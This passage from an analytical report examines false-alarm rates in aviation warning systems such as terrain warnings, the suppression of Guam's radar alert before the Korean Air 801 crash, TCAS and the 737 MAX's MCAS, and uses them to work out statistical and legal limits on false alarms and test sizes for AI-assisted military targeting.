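Alarm fatigue hardly seems the problem with numbers this low, but the British regulator worried that crews who expect a false alarm will react more slowly to a real one. Bateman (2008), in *Indispensable Upgrades*, objected that flight recorders often lack the details needed to judge whether an alert was unwanted. He argued that aircraft with the latest software, a current database and GPS had hardly any unwanted alerts. He had an obvious interest in the answer, but the system does depend on current data. IATA's *Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS) Database Validity*, a safety notice from the airlines' trade association, points out that new obstacles and airports make the database go out of date. A working unit with an old database can therefore miss a new mast or give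 a warning during a normal landing at a new airport.

The equipment also stores data from 20 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it, and an analysis in a Flight Safety Foundation article used these recordings to see whether crews had responded. They responded most often to wind-shear warnings, followed by warnings that the aircraft was close to the ground with its landing gear still up. The analysis would miss any response that began more than 10 seconds after the alert, so it measures only prompt responses. Bateman concluded from his own review of incidents that most pilots do recover after an alert.

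### Guam, 1997

Air traffic controllers have their own terrain warning, called minimum safe altitude warning. A computer at the radar site compares the altitude reported by each aircraft's transponder with a stored minimum for that area. If the aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the controller gets an alert and must radio the warning to the pilot.

The warning system on Guam originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. Controllers complained of many nuisance warnings. In 1993 FAA technicians developed new software that suppressed every alert within 54 miles, and it went into operation in February 1995. This left a ring one mile wide, far from the airport, with about 3.6% of the original area (1 − 54²/55²). FAA representatives described the change as a temporary fix, but the agency could not later explain the specific reasons for it.

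FAA evaluators noticed the restriction in July 1995 but recorded it as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. A new software version in April 1996 kept the restriction, and the report on the next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it.

On 6 August 1997, at night and in rain, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on its approach and hit a hill about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people aboard. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) identifies the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to check him. It lists the FAA's suppression of the warning system as a contributing factor.

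Investigators reran the flight through the software with its original settings and found that the alert would have come 64 seconds before impact. They judged that long enough for the approach controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew and the crew to climb. A second display, which used a simpler rule and had no sound, did show an alert about six seconds before the crash, but the controller was not watching the flight. He might have missed a visual alert at 64 seconds too, but the suppressed system also had an audible alarm.

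Within 17 days of the crash, the FAA had adjusted the settings and restored full coverage. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the roughly 900 days of suppression would have spared them about 16,000 nuisance alarms, but it also blocked one alert that might have saved 228 people. Nobody could have known in 1995 that this would be the outcome, but the FAA could have counted the alarms, tried milder settings first and set an end date. Researchers have since used controllers' radar records to study a separate question, whether people who hear 18 unneeded alarms a day still react to a real one.

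The FAA had also been warned about the risk of suppressing alerts. In 1989 a USAir Boeing 737 descended too early at Kansas City and struck four transmission cables inside an area where the FAA had suppressed alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. In October 1993, when the Guam software was already under development, the FAA reported that it had issued guidance to that effect.

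Other sites had similar problems. At Aspen, Colorado, the warning function was out of service because the mountains caused so many false alerts. After a fatal crash in Maryland in 1996, an investigator found heavy paper taped over the alarm's only loudspeaker in the radar room responsible for the flight. An FAA review after the Guam crash found that staff at three facilities had entered heights above the ground where the software expected heights above sea level. At two of them, aircraft had to be hundreds of feet lower than intended before an alert would sound. Like the misalignment of the Iranian launcher, these faults were in how the systems were set up, so a factory test could not have found them.

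### Collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point of approach. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the risk persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction about climbing or descending that pilots should normally follow.

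*Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) provides the best public count. It examines 36,689 resolution advisories from Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Southern California and Dallas in 2008 and 2009, or about ten a day per area if all five sites recorded for the full two years. The FAA was still building its monitoring network then, so the true average was probably higher. The study doesn't give total flight hours, so the count can't be converted to an hourly rate.

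Most of the advisories arose from normal traffic. US controllers routinely keep aircraft flying on instruments 500 feet above or below those flying visually, but TCAS treats any vertical gap under 600 feet as a possible threat if the aircraft are also close horizontally. Two airliners 1,000 feet apart can also trigger an advisory when one is climbing quickly towards its assigned level, because TCAS has no information about the planned level-off and projects the climb past it. The shares of all advisories were as follows.

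| Flight paths | About 500 feet apart | About 1,000 feet apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both level | 51% | 0% |
| One levelling off | 14% | 5% |
| Both levelling off | 1% | 2% |
| **Total** | **66%** | **7%** |

The International Civil Aviation Organization calls an advisory "unnecessary" if the system followed its specification but there was no risk of collision. By that definition, about 73% of the advisories may have been nuisance alerts. Olszta and Olson are reluctant to draw that conclusion. TCAS's designers deliberately included an advisory for level aircraft 500 feet apart, because pilots have very little time to react if one aircraft suddenly climbs or descends. This advisory usually tells pilots only to keep doing what they are doing. Just 15% of the advisories linked to normal spacing called for a climb or descent, or about 11% of all advisories (some 4,000). The nuisance share is therefore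 either about 73% or about 11%, depending on whether an alert that requires no action counts as a nuisance. A contract for a targeting system that limits "nuisance alerts" without defining them would have the same ambiguity.

Advisories caused by 1,000-foot spacing also often occurred at particular points near Los Angeles and Dallas where arriving and departing routes cross. Many of the 36,689 records are therefore repeats of a few situations.

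### How service data changed the software

TCAS has gone through several versions, partly because of experience in use. Version 6.04, available from late 1992, was designed to reduce nuisance advisories and make the system fit better with air traffic control (Drumm, 1996). European authorities later cut the vertical spacing between aircraft at high altitude from 2,000 to 1,000 feet so that more aircraft could share the airspace. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) warned that version 6.04a produced more nuisance alerts under the new spacing and urged operators to move to version 7.0. Version 6.04a's earlier nuisance rate no longer applied, even though the software had not changed.

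Version 7.0 had faults too. Monitoring and modelling by the FAA and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, led to two proposed changes, which Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar evaluated at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. One made TCAS better at reversing its instruction when the other aircraft does not do what it should. Such a situation arose in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend instead of its TCAS instruction to climb. The other change replaced the spoken phrase "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", because some pilots had responded to the original by manoeuvring the wrong way. Version 7.1 included both changes. For a later system, Eurocontrol ran simulations of close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, as its *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022)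 describes.

During a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder sends the details to ground radars, and the FAA's programme records them automatically, so the monitoring does not depend on pilots' reports (Olson and Olszta, 2010, *TCAS Operational Performance Assessment in the U.S. National Airspace*). Engineers therefore get data on routine alerts as well as accidents. Lincoln Laboratory removes the aircraft's identity and the day of the month before storing the data, which gives pilots less reason to fear being recorded.

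### The Boeing 737 MAX

In all these systems a false alarm only prompts a person to act, but on the 737 MAX a false sensor reading made the aircraft act without pilot input.

Boeing had added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve handling when the nose is high. Two sensors measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Senate Commerce Committee explains that MCAS, as delivered, switched on in manual flight with the flaps retracted if either sensor's reading exceeded a threshold. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. One faulty sensor could therefore activate MCAS even if the other showed a normal angle.

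A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, the flight-control software MCAS responded to false sensor readings and kept pushing the nose down after the pilots countered it.

Boeing had considered unintended activation beforehand, and its safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. According to Aerospace America, Boeing's test pilots practised overriding an erroneous activation in simulator tests in 2016, but without the other alerts that could come with it. A false angle-of-attack reading also disturbs the airspeed and altitude displays and can set off a stall warning that shakes the control column. The crews had to find the cause during these alerts, and NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety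 Assessment Process* (2019) concluded that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB noted that the assumption followed FAA guidance, which gave no clear direction on how to account for several simultaneous alerts.

It was possible for a crew to recover from the fault. The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots encountered it on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. Of the three flights publicly known to have had the fault, this was the only one that survived.

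The assumed recovery rate greatly affects the expected crash rate. Suppose a false reading triggers MCAS once in a million flights. If 99.9% of crews recover, the result is one crash in a billion flights, roughly in line with aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. If only a third recover, it is one in 1.5 million. The sensor and software are the same in both cases, so testing them alone could not show which crash rate to expect. Three flights are far too few to estimate the real recovery rate, but they are enough to make 99.9% implausible.

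Boeing's redesign makes a false activation less likely by comparing the two sensors and keeping MCAS off if they disagree. It also limits MCAS to one activation per event and leaves the pilot enough control to overcome it, so that a false activation is easier to survive.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

MCAS is the closest civil counterpart to a weapon that fires unless a person objects, such as Patriot in automatic mode. A safety case for such a weapon should not assume that the operator will intervene, so it needs a measurement of what share of ordinary crews stop a false engagement in time when other alarms are sounding and they have no advance notice of the fault.

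The experience at Guam applies to weapons too. Staff who can't bear the alerts will silence them, either through an official change or by taping over the alarm, so approval should cover the settings actually in use, and every suppression should expire unless someone renews it. Moving a military unit to busier airspace or a different city is comparable to the change in European spacing.

But much of aviation's success depends on conditions that combat lacks. TCAS works because other aircraft carry transponders that reply to its signals. An enemy aircraft will not reply, and the Tornado probably could not. Terrain warning systems can also rely on mountains staying in place, whereas an enemy can study a classifier and build decoys to fool it. Civil aviation now faces some deception too. Spoofed GPS signals near war zones have triggered false terrain warnings on airliners, and some crews have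 responded by switching the warnings off.

Military systems also get far less use than civil ones. At the pace of the 2003 Iraq campaign, coalition aircraft would need about 120 years to match the 60 million flights in the early EGPWS record, and by then both the software and the enemy would have changed. Civil aviation can discover a fault that occurs once in ten million flights by monitoring normal service. Militaries will usually not get such evidence from operations, so more of the proof has to come from tests before deployment.

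Aviation investigators can also establish afterwards whether an alert was right. They have the radar track, the terrain and often the pilots' accounts, and airlines must report serious events. After a military strike, the evidence may lie under rubble in enemy territory, and the force that fired may classify whatever it learns. Errors that nobody confirms are not counted, so the recorded false-alarm rate is too low.

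The biggest difference is in how operators can respond to an alert. A crew that pulls up on a false terrain warning loses a few minutes and some fuel, so airlines can train pilots to obey first and investigate later, even if seven warnings in eight are false. A missile battery that followed the same rule, with the same share of false warnings, would fire seven missiles at harmless aircraft for every one it fired at an attacker.

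## How to set the false-alarm limit

The highest acceptable false-alarm rate for a missile battery depends on how many harmless objects it examines for each real threat and how sure someone must be before firing. Choosing a round number such as 1% ignores both factors.

### From precision to a false-alarm rate

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, links the false-alarm rate to precision:

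precision = (D × b) / (D × b + F × (1 − b)).

Here D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and b the base rate. The numerator is the share of all objects that are real threats and set off an alert. The denominator adds the harmless objects that set one off too. Dividing everything by b gives a handier version,

precision = D / (D + R × F),

in which R is the number of harmless objects per real threat.

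The Defense Science Board put R, the number of harmless tracks per hostile missile, at about 4,000 for Patriot in Iraq. Suppose a system there detects 99% of hostile missiles and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tracks. For each missile, it raises an average of 0.99 correct alerts and 4 false ones, so its precision is 0.99 / 4.99, or about 20%, even though it classifies 99.9% of all tracks correctly. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely improve precision, which is low almost entirely because of the false alerts (R × F).

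To set a limit, solve the formula for F:

F = D × (1 − precision) / (precision × R).

If 99% of alerts have to be correct, the false-alarm rate F can be at most 0.0000025, or 2.5 false alarms per million harmless tracks. The table gives the limit on false alarms per million harmless objects for other cases, all with a 99% detection rate.

| Harmless objects per real threat | 50% precision | 90% precision | 99% precision |
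|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 248 | 28 | 2.5 |

Patriot's two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties come to about 49 per million, some 20 times the strictest figure in the table.

Safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which the board also recommended, could make the limit easier to meet without a better classifier. If corridors kept 90% of friendly flights out of the batteries' reach, R would fall to 400 and the limit would rise from 2.5 to 25 per million.

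R also changes from day to day. When nobody attacks, every alert is false, however good the system is. A specification should therefore use the highest R in the approved operating conditions and also cap the expected number of false alarms. At a rate of 2.5 false alarms per million sorties, 41,000 sorties would be expected to produce about 0.1 false alarms.

All these figures assume that each track gives the system one chance to be wrong, but a radar looks at an aircraft many times. If each sortie meant 100 looks and errors on different looks were independent, the limit per look would have to be 100 times stricter, about one in 40 million. If the same errors repeated on every look, the limit per track could apply to each look unchanged. Since real systems make both kinds of error, it is safer to set the limit per track, covering the whole time the system tracks the aircraft.

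### When a strike is worth the risk

The 99% was an arbitrary choice. A less arbitrary figure can come from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the target is valid, C(false) the cost of striking a harmless object and C(miss) the cost of leaving a valid target alone. Striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false), and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Striking is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which rearranges to

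p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss)).

The formula covers only mistakes about the target itself. Harm to bystanders near a valid target is a separate calculation.

Suppose a battery's screen shows an incoming anti-radiation missile. A real missile would kill ten people on average if nobody stopped it, and a mistaken shot would kill the two crew of a friendly jet. The operators should fire if p, the probability that the missile is real, exceeds 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%. This threshold depends on what else the object could be. If one in ten of the harmless tracks is an airliner with 150 people aboard, a mistaken shot kills 16.8 people on average (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 150), and the threshold rises to 63%.

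Suppose analysts believe an enemy commander is staying in a house, and a strike on it would kill five civilians if they are wrong. Suppose also that waiting a day for better information creates a 1% chance that he escapes and goes on to kill five people, an average of 0.05 deaths. The threshold is then 5 / 5.05, or 99%.

The two limits differ mainly because of how much is lost by waiting. C(miss) is the loss from not striking *now*, which may be far less than the full value of the target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew did not have to attack at once, so they moved to get a different view and saw that the figures were children.

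The lower threshold for self-defence should apply only while the danger lasts. Lewis and Ilachinski found that some air strikes in Afghanistan began in self-defence but continued after the threat had passed, without the approval required for an offensive strike. A system that switches to a lower threshold under attack needs a rule for when to switch back.

If the weapon under attack has no crew and protects nobody, C(miss) is only the price of the hardware, so there is little reason to fire on weak evidence. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Larry Lewis's proposal that such a machine should move closer and look again, even if it risks being destroyed. The same article reports that by about 2020, US Army Patriot crews could engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but usually left ballistic and anti-radiation missiles to automatic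 mode. Separate limits for separate kinds of target make sense, but this division would not have protected the Tornado, because the software had labelled it an anti-radiation missile.

### The threshold is a minimum for each shot

Using the 17% as the required precision in Bayes' rule would set the false-alarm limit too high. With 4,000 harmless tracks per missile, it would permit a false-alarm rate of about 0.12%, which means five friendly jets shot down for every missile. Over nine missiles, the battery would kill 90 aircrew to save 90 people, so the coalition would be no better off than with the battery switched off.

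The threshold applies to the weakest evidence on which a crew should fire, while precision is an average over all shots, whether the evidence for them was strong or weak. A system whose precision only equals the threshold breaks even, so one worth deploying must have much higher precision.

Using the threshold for individual shots also requires an actual probability, and a classifier's score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance that the object is a missile. Sensor data multiply the prior odds by how much likelier a missile is than a harmless aircraft to produce those data. If the prior odds are 1 to 4,000, a missile must be 800 times as likely to produce the data for the probability to reach 17%, and 396,000 times as likely for it to reach 99%. Developers who tune a score on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft start from odds of 1 to 1, so their "99%" would correspond to only about 2.4% over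 Iraq.

### Wrongful strikes at 1,000 targets a day

A false-alarm probability that sounds strict for one strike can still allow many false alarms over a campaign. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The pace later slowed. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that US forces were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

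The expected number of wrongful strikes per day is the number of targets struck multiplied by the share that are wrong.

| Share of struck targets that are wrong | 400 targets a day | 1,000 a day | 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 50 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 4 | 10 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 1 | 24 |

The share in the first column is one minus precision, not the false-alarm rate. With 100 harmless objects per real target, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is enough to make 1% of the struck targets wrong. Even in the 0.1% row, a force striking 1,000 targets a day has about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful strike each day, if errors are independent.

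The table counts every wrongful strike as one, although some are far worse than others. On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. Reports indicate that AI systems played a part in the operation, but Woodcock and Dorsey put more emphasis on the intelligence database behind it. People with access to the database reportedly knew its entries relevant to Minab were out of date. A former analyst said many records had gone years without review, although internal rules required one every three to five years. By mid-July, the US Department of Defense had issued no official statement on the strike.

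If this account is right, the school would still have been on the list even if a classifier had passed every image test. The false-alarm limit therefore has to cover the whole process that produces a target, including old records, and should be stricter for buildings that could hold many people.

### Whether the law supplies a number

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has not joined. Under it, an attacker who is in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school is not in military use. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) traces the drafting history and finds that the negotiators never settled how much doubt should prevent an attack. States do attack despite some doubt. Under the British manual, a person in doubtful cases is presumed to be a civilian only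 when the doubt is "substantial", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The 2016 edition of the US manual rules out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", which excludes little more than guesswork.

US forces have long used the phrase "reasonable certainty". For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a 2013 policy required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. The Trump administration later reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues that the label matters less than the circumstances. A headquarters with good surveillance and weeks to decide may legally need something close to certainty, whereas a soldier under fire needs much less. The cost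 threshold gives the same pattern, because waiting does less harm when there is more time to decide.

Schmitt and Schauss describe a more exact proposal by Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, to borrow standards of proof from US constitutional law. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack enemy soldiers and military equipment, and probable cause would be enough for objects that normally have civilian uses. An attack on a civilian who has joined the fighting would need a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Irregular targets outside areas of active fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof. Only preponderance translates easily into a number, just over 50%. Since probable cause is a lower standard, Corn's scheme seems to permit an attack on a house that is more likely to be civilian than military.

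Schmitt and Schauss prefer a comparison of expected values. An attack is lawful, in their view, when the value of the desired effect times the probability of achieving it exceeds the value of the unintended harm times the probability of causing it. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a valid target and a mistaken one, their formula reduces to

p > H / (H + N × V),

where H is the harm from a mistake, V is the value of the desired effect and N is how far hitting the target would bring that effect about. This is the cost threshold again with one useful addition. Suppose that crippling an enemy's command is worth 10 and a mistake costs 5. If killing the commander would cripple it for certain, the threshold is 33%. If a deputy would probably take over at once and N is 0.1, the threshold is 83%. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, since nobody can put exact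 figures on these values.

The law thus sets no single number for testers, but it does limit what they can claim. A system with 20% precision fails even the more-likely-than-not standard, so its alerts can justify only a closer look. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a high score does not excuse them from a check they had time to make. The standard applies to each attack separately, so it does not cap the total number of wrongful strikes. Staff could be 99% sure of each of 13,000 targets, which would satisfy most readings of "reasonable certainty", and still expect 130 wrongful strikes.

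Test results can also affect legal responsibility. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), an article co-written by the reporter Azmat Khan, discusses the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's distinction between reasonable and unreasonable mistakes. When an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, its crew believed the building was a Yugoslav military supply office because they had an outdated map. Milanovic considers the mistake honest but probably unreasonable, since feasible precautions would have prevented it. A commander whose test report shows that one alert in five is wrong would find it hard to call an error reasonable if nobody had checked the alert.

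### Objections to pricing lives

The cost threshold treats a death from a wrongful strike and a death from a missed attacker as the same kind of loss. Haque (2012) rejects this balancing in *Killing in the Fog of War*, arguing that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop somebody else from doing so. Before attacking, a soldier must therefore have a minimum level of certainty, a reasonable belief that the target is a combatant, whatever the benefits. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the benefits shrink. A soldier who sees three armed men threatening nobody would need to be convinced that they are insurgents, but reasonable belief is enough if the soldier thinks they are about to attack a much larger group.

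The formula can account for part of this objection. If each wrongful killing counts five times as much as a death that the battery failed to prevent, the self-defence threshold rises from 17% to 50% (10 / 20). A fixed minimum is harder to account for, because it may forbid a shot that would save lives on average. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum but sets it at preponderance of the evidence. It also argues that weighting killing more heavily above that minimum counts the same consideration twice, and that soldiers owe special duties to one another. With a minimum of 50%, a crew who thought it 30% likely that a missile was about to hit them would have to hold fire. Many soldiers would refuse to accept that, but a government can reasonably accept it for a machine that guards only equipment.

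Another worry is that the people who choose the values of C(miss) and C(false) are not the ones harmed by errors. An officer under pressure to produce targets can inflate C(miss) by describing every target as urgent, and the civilians who would die from a false alarm have no say in C(false).

Any firing threshold implies a judgement about how bad a missed attack is relative to a wrongful strike, even if nobody states it. A force that fires at a 17% probability that the target is hostile is treating a missed attack as five times as bad as a wrongful strike, while one that waits for 90% is treating a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed attack. Writing the ratio down at least lets a lawyer or a minister object to it. It is probably sensible to use the threshold calculated from this ratio to set different limits for different roles, and to add a minimum that no claim of urgency can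 lower.

### Human performance as a yardstick

The limit could also be based on the error rate of the people the system would assist or replace. If trained crews wrongly strike one target in 200, there is little reason to use a machine that does worse. But the published studies don't give the crews' actual error rate.

Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, a research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that such harm came from attacks on valid targets with civilians nearby. CNA found that in about half the incidents, the forces had mistaken civilians for the enemy and attacked them.

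The figures for misidentification in Iraq and Syria look very different from those for Afghanistan. *“Mistakes” in War* draws on more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian harm from air strikes between 2014 and 2018. The New York Times found misidentification in only 4% of the cases that the military judged credible, but it was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites that the newspaper's reporters visited. This gap suggests that many such errors are missing from the military's files, although the visited sites were not a random sample. Some of the difference from Afghanistan may also come from how harm was categorized, since CNA sorts all harm under two main causes and the newspaper used more.

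All these figures are shares of harmful incidents. Calculating an error rate per decision also requires knowing how often strikes harm civilians. Suppose, for illustration, that one strike in 20 does. If misidentification accounts for 4% of those cases, 0.2% of all strikes hit misidentified people. At 17% the rate is 0.85%, and at 50% it is 2.5%. With 1,000 targets a day, the human baseline would be between 2 and 25 wrongful strikes a day, which is too wide a range to set a limit. The range also leaves out mistaken strikes that hurt nobody or that nobody reported.

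Human performance also improves. After CNA's findings led to new guidance in Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and continued to fall. A machine that only matched the crews of 2008 would therefore have performed worse than the crews of 2010.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that it makes little sense to ask whether people or machines are more accurate, because the two produce targeting decisions together. They also fear that fast, automated campaigns will gradually change what counts as a "reasonable" mistake. The first point calls for comparing crews with the system against crews without it, on the same cases and at the same pace. The second is a good reason to set the baseline before the system arrives and not to lower it afterwards.

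The comparison should also include the number of strikes. A system that halves the error rate but leads to ten times as many strikes produces five times as many wrongful ones. There is little field evidence so far. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early US military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the AI was introduced, though this does not prove that the AI caused the increase.

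### Numerical precedents

Engineers in other fields already set numerical limits on the risk of disaster. In civil aviation, US and European regulators require that any failure condition that could destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, meaning about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from the existing accident rate. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so the target for all systems together was one in ten million. Regulators assumed that each aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each condition one in a billion.

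The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to a single failure condition and is only a share of the total allowed for the aircraft. If coalition sorties in 2003 averaged two hours, Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were one per 41,000 flight hours. That is about 240 times the catastrophic failure rate that aviation allows for all of an aircraft's systems combined.

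A limit can be abandoned if the equipment cannot meet it, as happened with US policy on cluster munitions. These weapons scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and remain dangerous. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that from 2019 it would use only types that leave at most 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Even at that rate, a shell with 88 bomblets would leave nearly one dud on average. In 2017, with too few replacements ready, the Pentagon dropped the deadline and let commanders keep using older stocks. Test figures have also proved optimistic. Manufacturers have typically given dud rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearers have often reported 10% to 30%. A limit is therefore of little use unless it states the conditions in which it applies and what happens if nobody meets it.

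In 1968, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set separate limits on accidental nuclear detonation for normal conditions and for accidents. In normal storage and handling, the chance that a weapon detonates through a fault of its own must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a crash, the limit is one in a million per event. A targeting system could likewise have one limit for normal operation and another for foreseeable trouble, such as a failed IFF transponder or a lost data link. Nobody could prove one in a billion by testing finished bombs, so weapon designers rely on several independent safety devices and estimate how often each would fail, but a single neural network has no such independent parts.

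These numbers can't be applied directly to targeting because the units differ, but the method of dividing up a total can. Suppose a government will accept an average of one wrongful strike in a month with 13,000 targets. It allots a tenth of that to the recognition software and the rest to old intelligence, human error and stray weapons. The software may then cause one wrongful strike per 130,000 targets. With 100 harmless objects per real target and 99% detection, its false-alarm rate must stay below about one in 13 million harmless objects. If every alert must also pass a separate check that lets through one false alarm in 1,000, and its errors are independent of the software's, the software's limit rises to about 76 per million harmless objects.

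## How many trials the limit requires

If 99% of a battery's alerts over Iraq had to be correct, Bayes' rule gives a limit of 2.5 false alarms per million harmless tracks. A limit like this is useful only if testers can show that a system meets it. The number of trials they need depends on the limit, the confidence level and how many failures the test allows.

### A test that allows no failures

Suppose a system wrongly flags a share p of all harmless objects. It handles one randomly chosen harmless object correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a system that is exactly at the limit to have little chance of passing. At a 95% confidence level that chance is 5%, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For any confidence level C, taking logarithms gives

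n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so at 95% confidence n is about 3 / p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse: if n trials produce no failure, the true rate is below about 3 / n with 95% confidence.

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
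|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 2.5 per million | 0.92 million | 1.20 million | 1.84 million |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 54% more. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control policies, distinguishes the confidence level, which accounts for the uncertainty of a finite test, from the limit, which is how much risk the user will accept. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim of "99% confidence" if the supplier doesn't state the limit.

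With 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit would pass only one test in 20, and a worse system would pass even fewer. This does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because if developers submit only bad systems, every system that passes is bad.

For the limit of 2.5 per million, the battery's software would have to process about 1.2 million independent harmless tracks without a false alarm. That is about 29 times the 41,000 sorties the coalition flew in the first month of the 2003 campaign, or nearly two and a half years of flying at the same pace.

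Measuring how often a system misses threats requires a separate test with real or realistic threats. To show a detection rate of at least 99%, the system has to detect 299 of them in a row. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas in 2003, but this shows only an engagement rate of at least 72%, because a system that engages 72% of missiles has a 5% chance of engaging nine in a row.

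### Tests that allow some failures

A zero-failure test is the shortest possible, but it rejects many good systems. If the limit is 0.1%, a system whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A system with a rate ten times lower than the limit still fails the test a quarter of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system needs a rate 58 times lower than the limit.

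Testers can reduce this risk by running more trials and allowing up to k failures. They choose n so that a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of producing k failures or fewer. The table shows the chance of passing for three such tests, all with a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Trials | True rate 0.01% | True rate 0.02% | True rate 0.05% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
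| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99% | 93% | 46% | 5% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | over 99% | over 99% | 77% | 5% |

The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) recommends giving decision-makers these probabilities for several levels of true performance, including a clearly unacceptable one. A programme office that sees only the 5% column may not realise that its test will probably reject a system twice as good as required.

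Testers have to set the number of allowed failures before the test begins. If a developer who fails a zero-failure test may try again with new objects, for up to ten attempts in total, a system exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

When a test of fixed length ends with some failures, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the true failure rate. One false alarm in 2,995 trials means a rate of at most 0.16%, with 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* uses this exact bound, which statisticians call Clopper-Pearson. Other valid bounds can require far more trials. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI regulation, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that does not tighten when failures are rare. Even with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million trials to establish a limit of 0.1%, roughly 500 times as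 many as the exact bound. The paper concedes that such a conservative bound might force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

### Rates per hour

For a warning system that watches the sky continuously, a limit on false alarms per hour is more natural. If false alarms occur at a constant average rate r, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3 / r. Showing that a system meets a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours, or four months, without a false alarm.

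Testing a limit of one false attack warning in ten years would take 30 years at a single installation. Thirty installations could complete the test in one year, but only if they face different conditions. Thirty computers that receive data from the same satellite would all mistake the same sunlit cloud for an attack.

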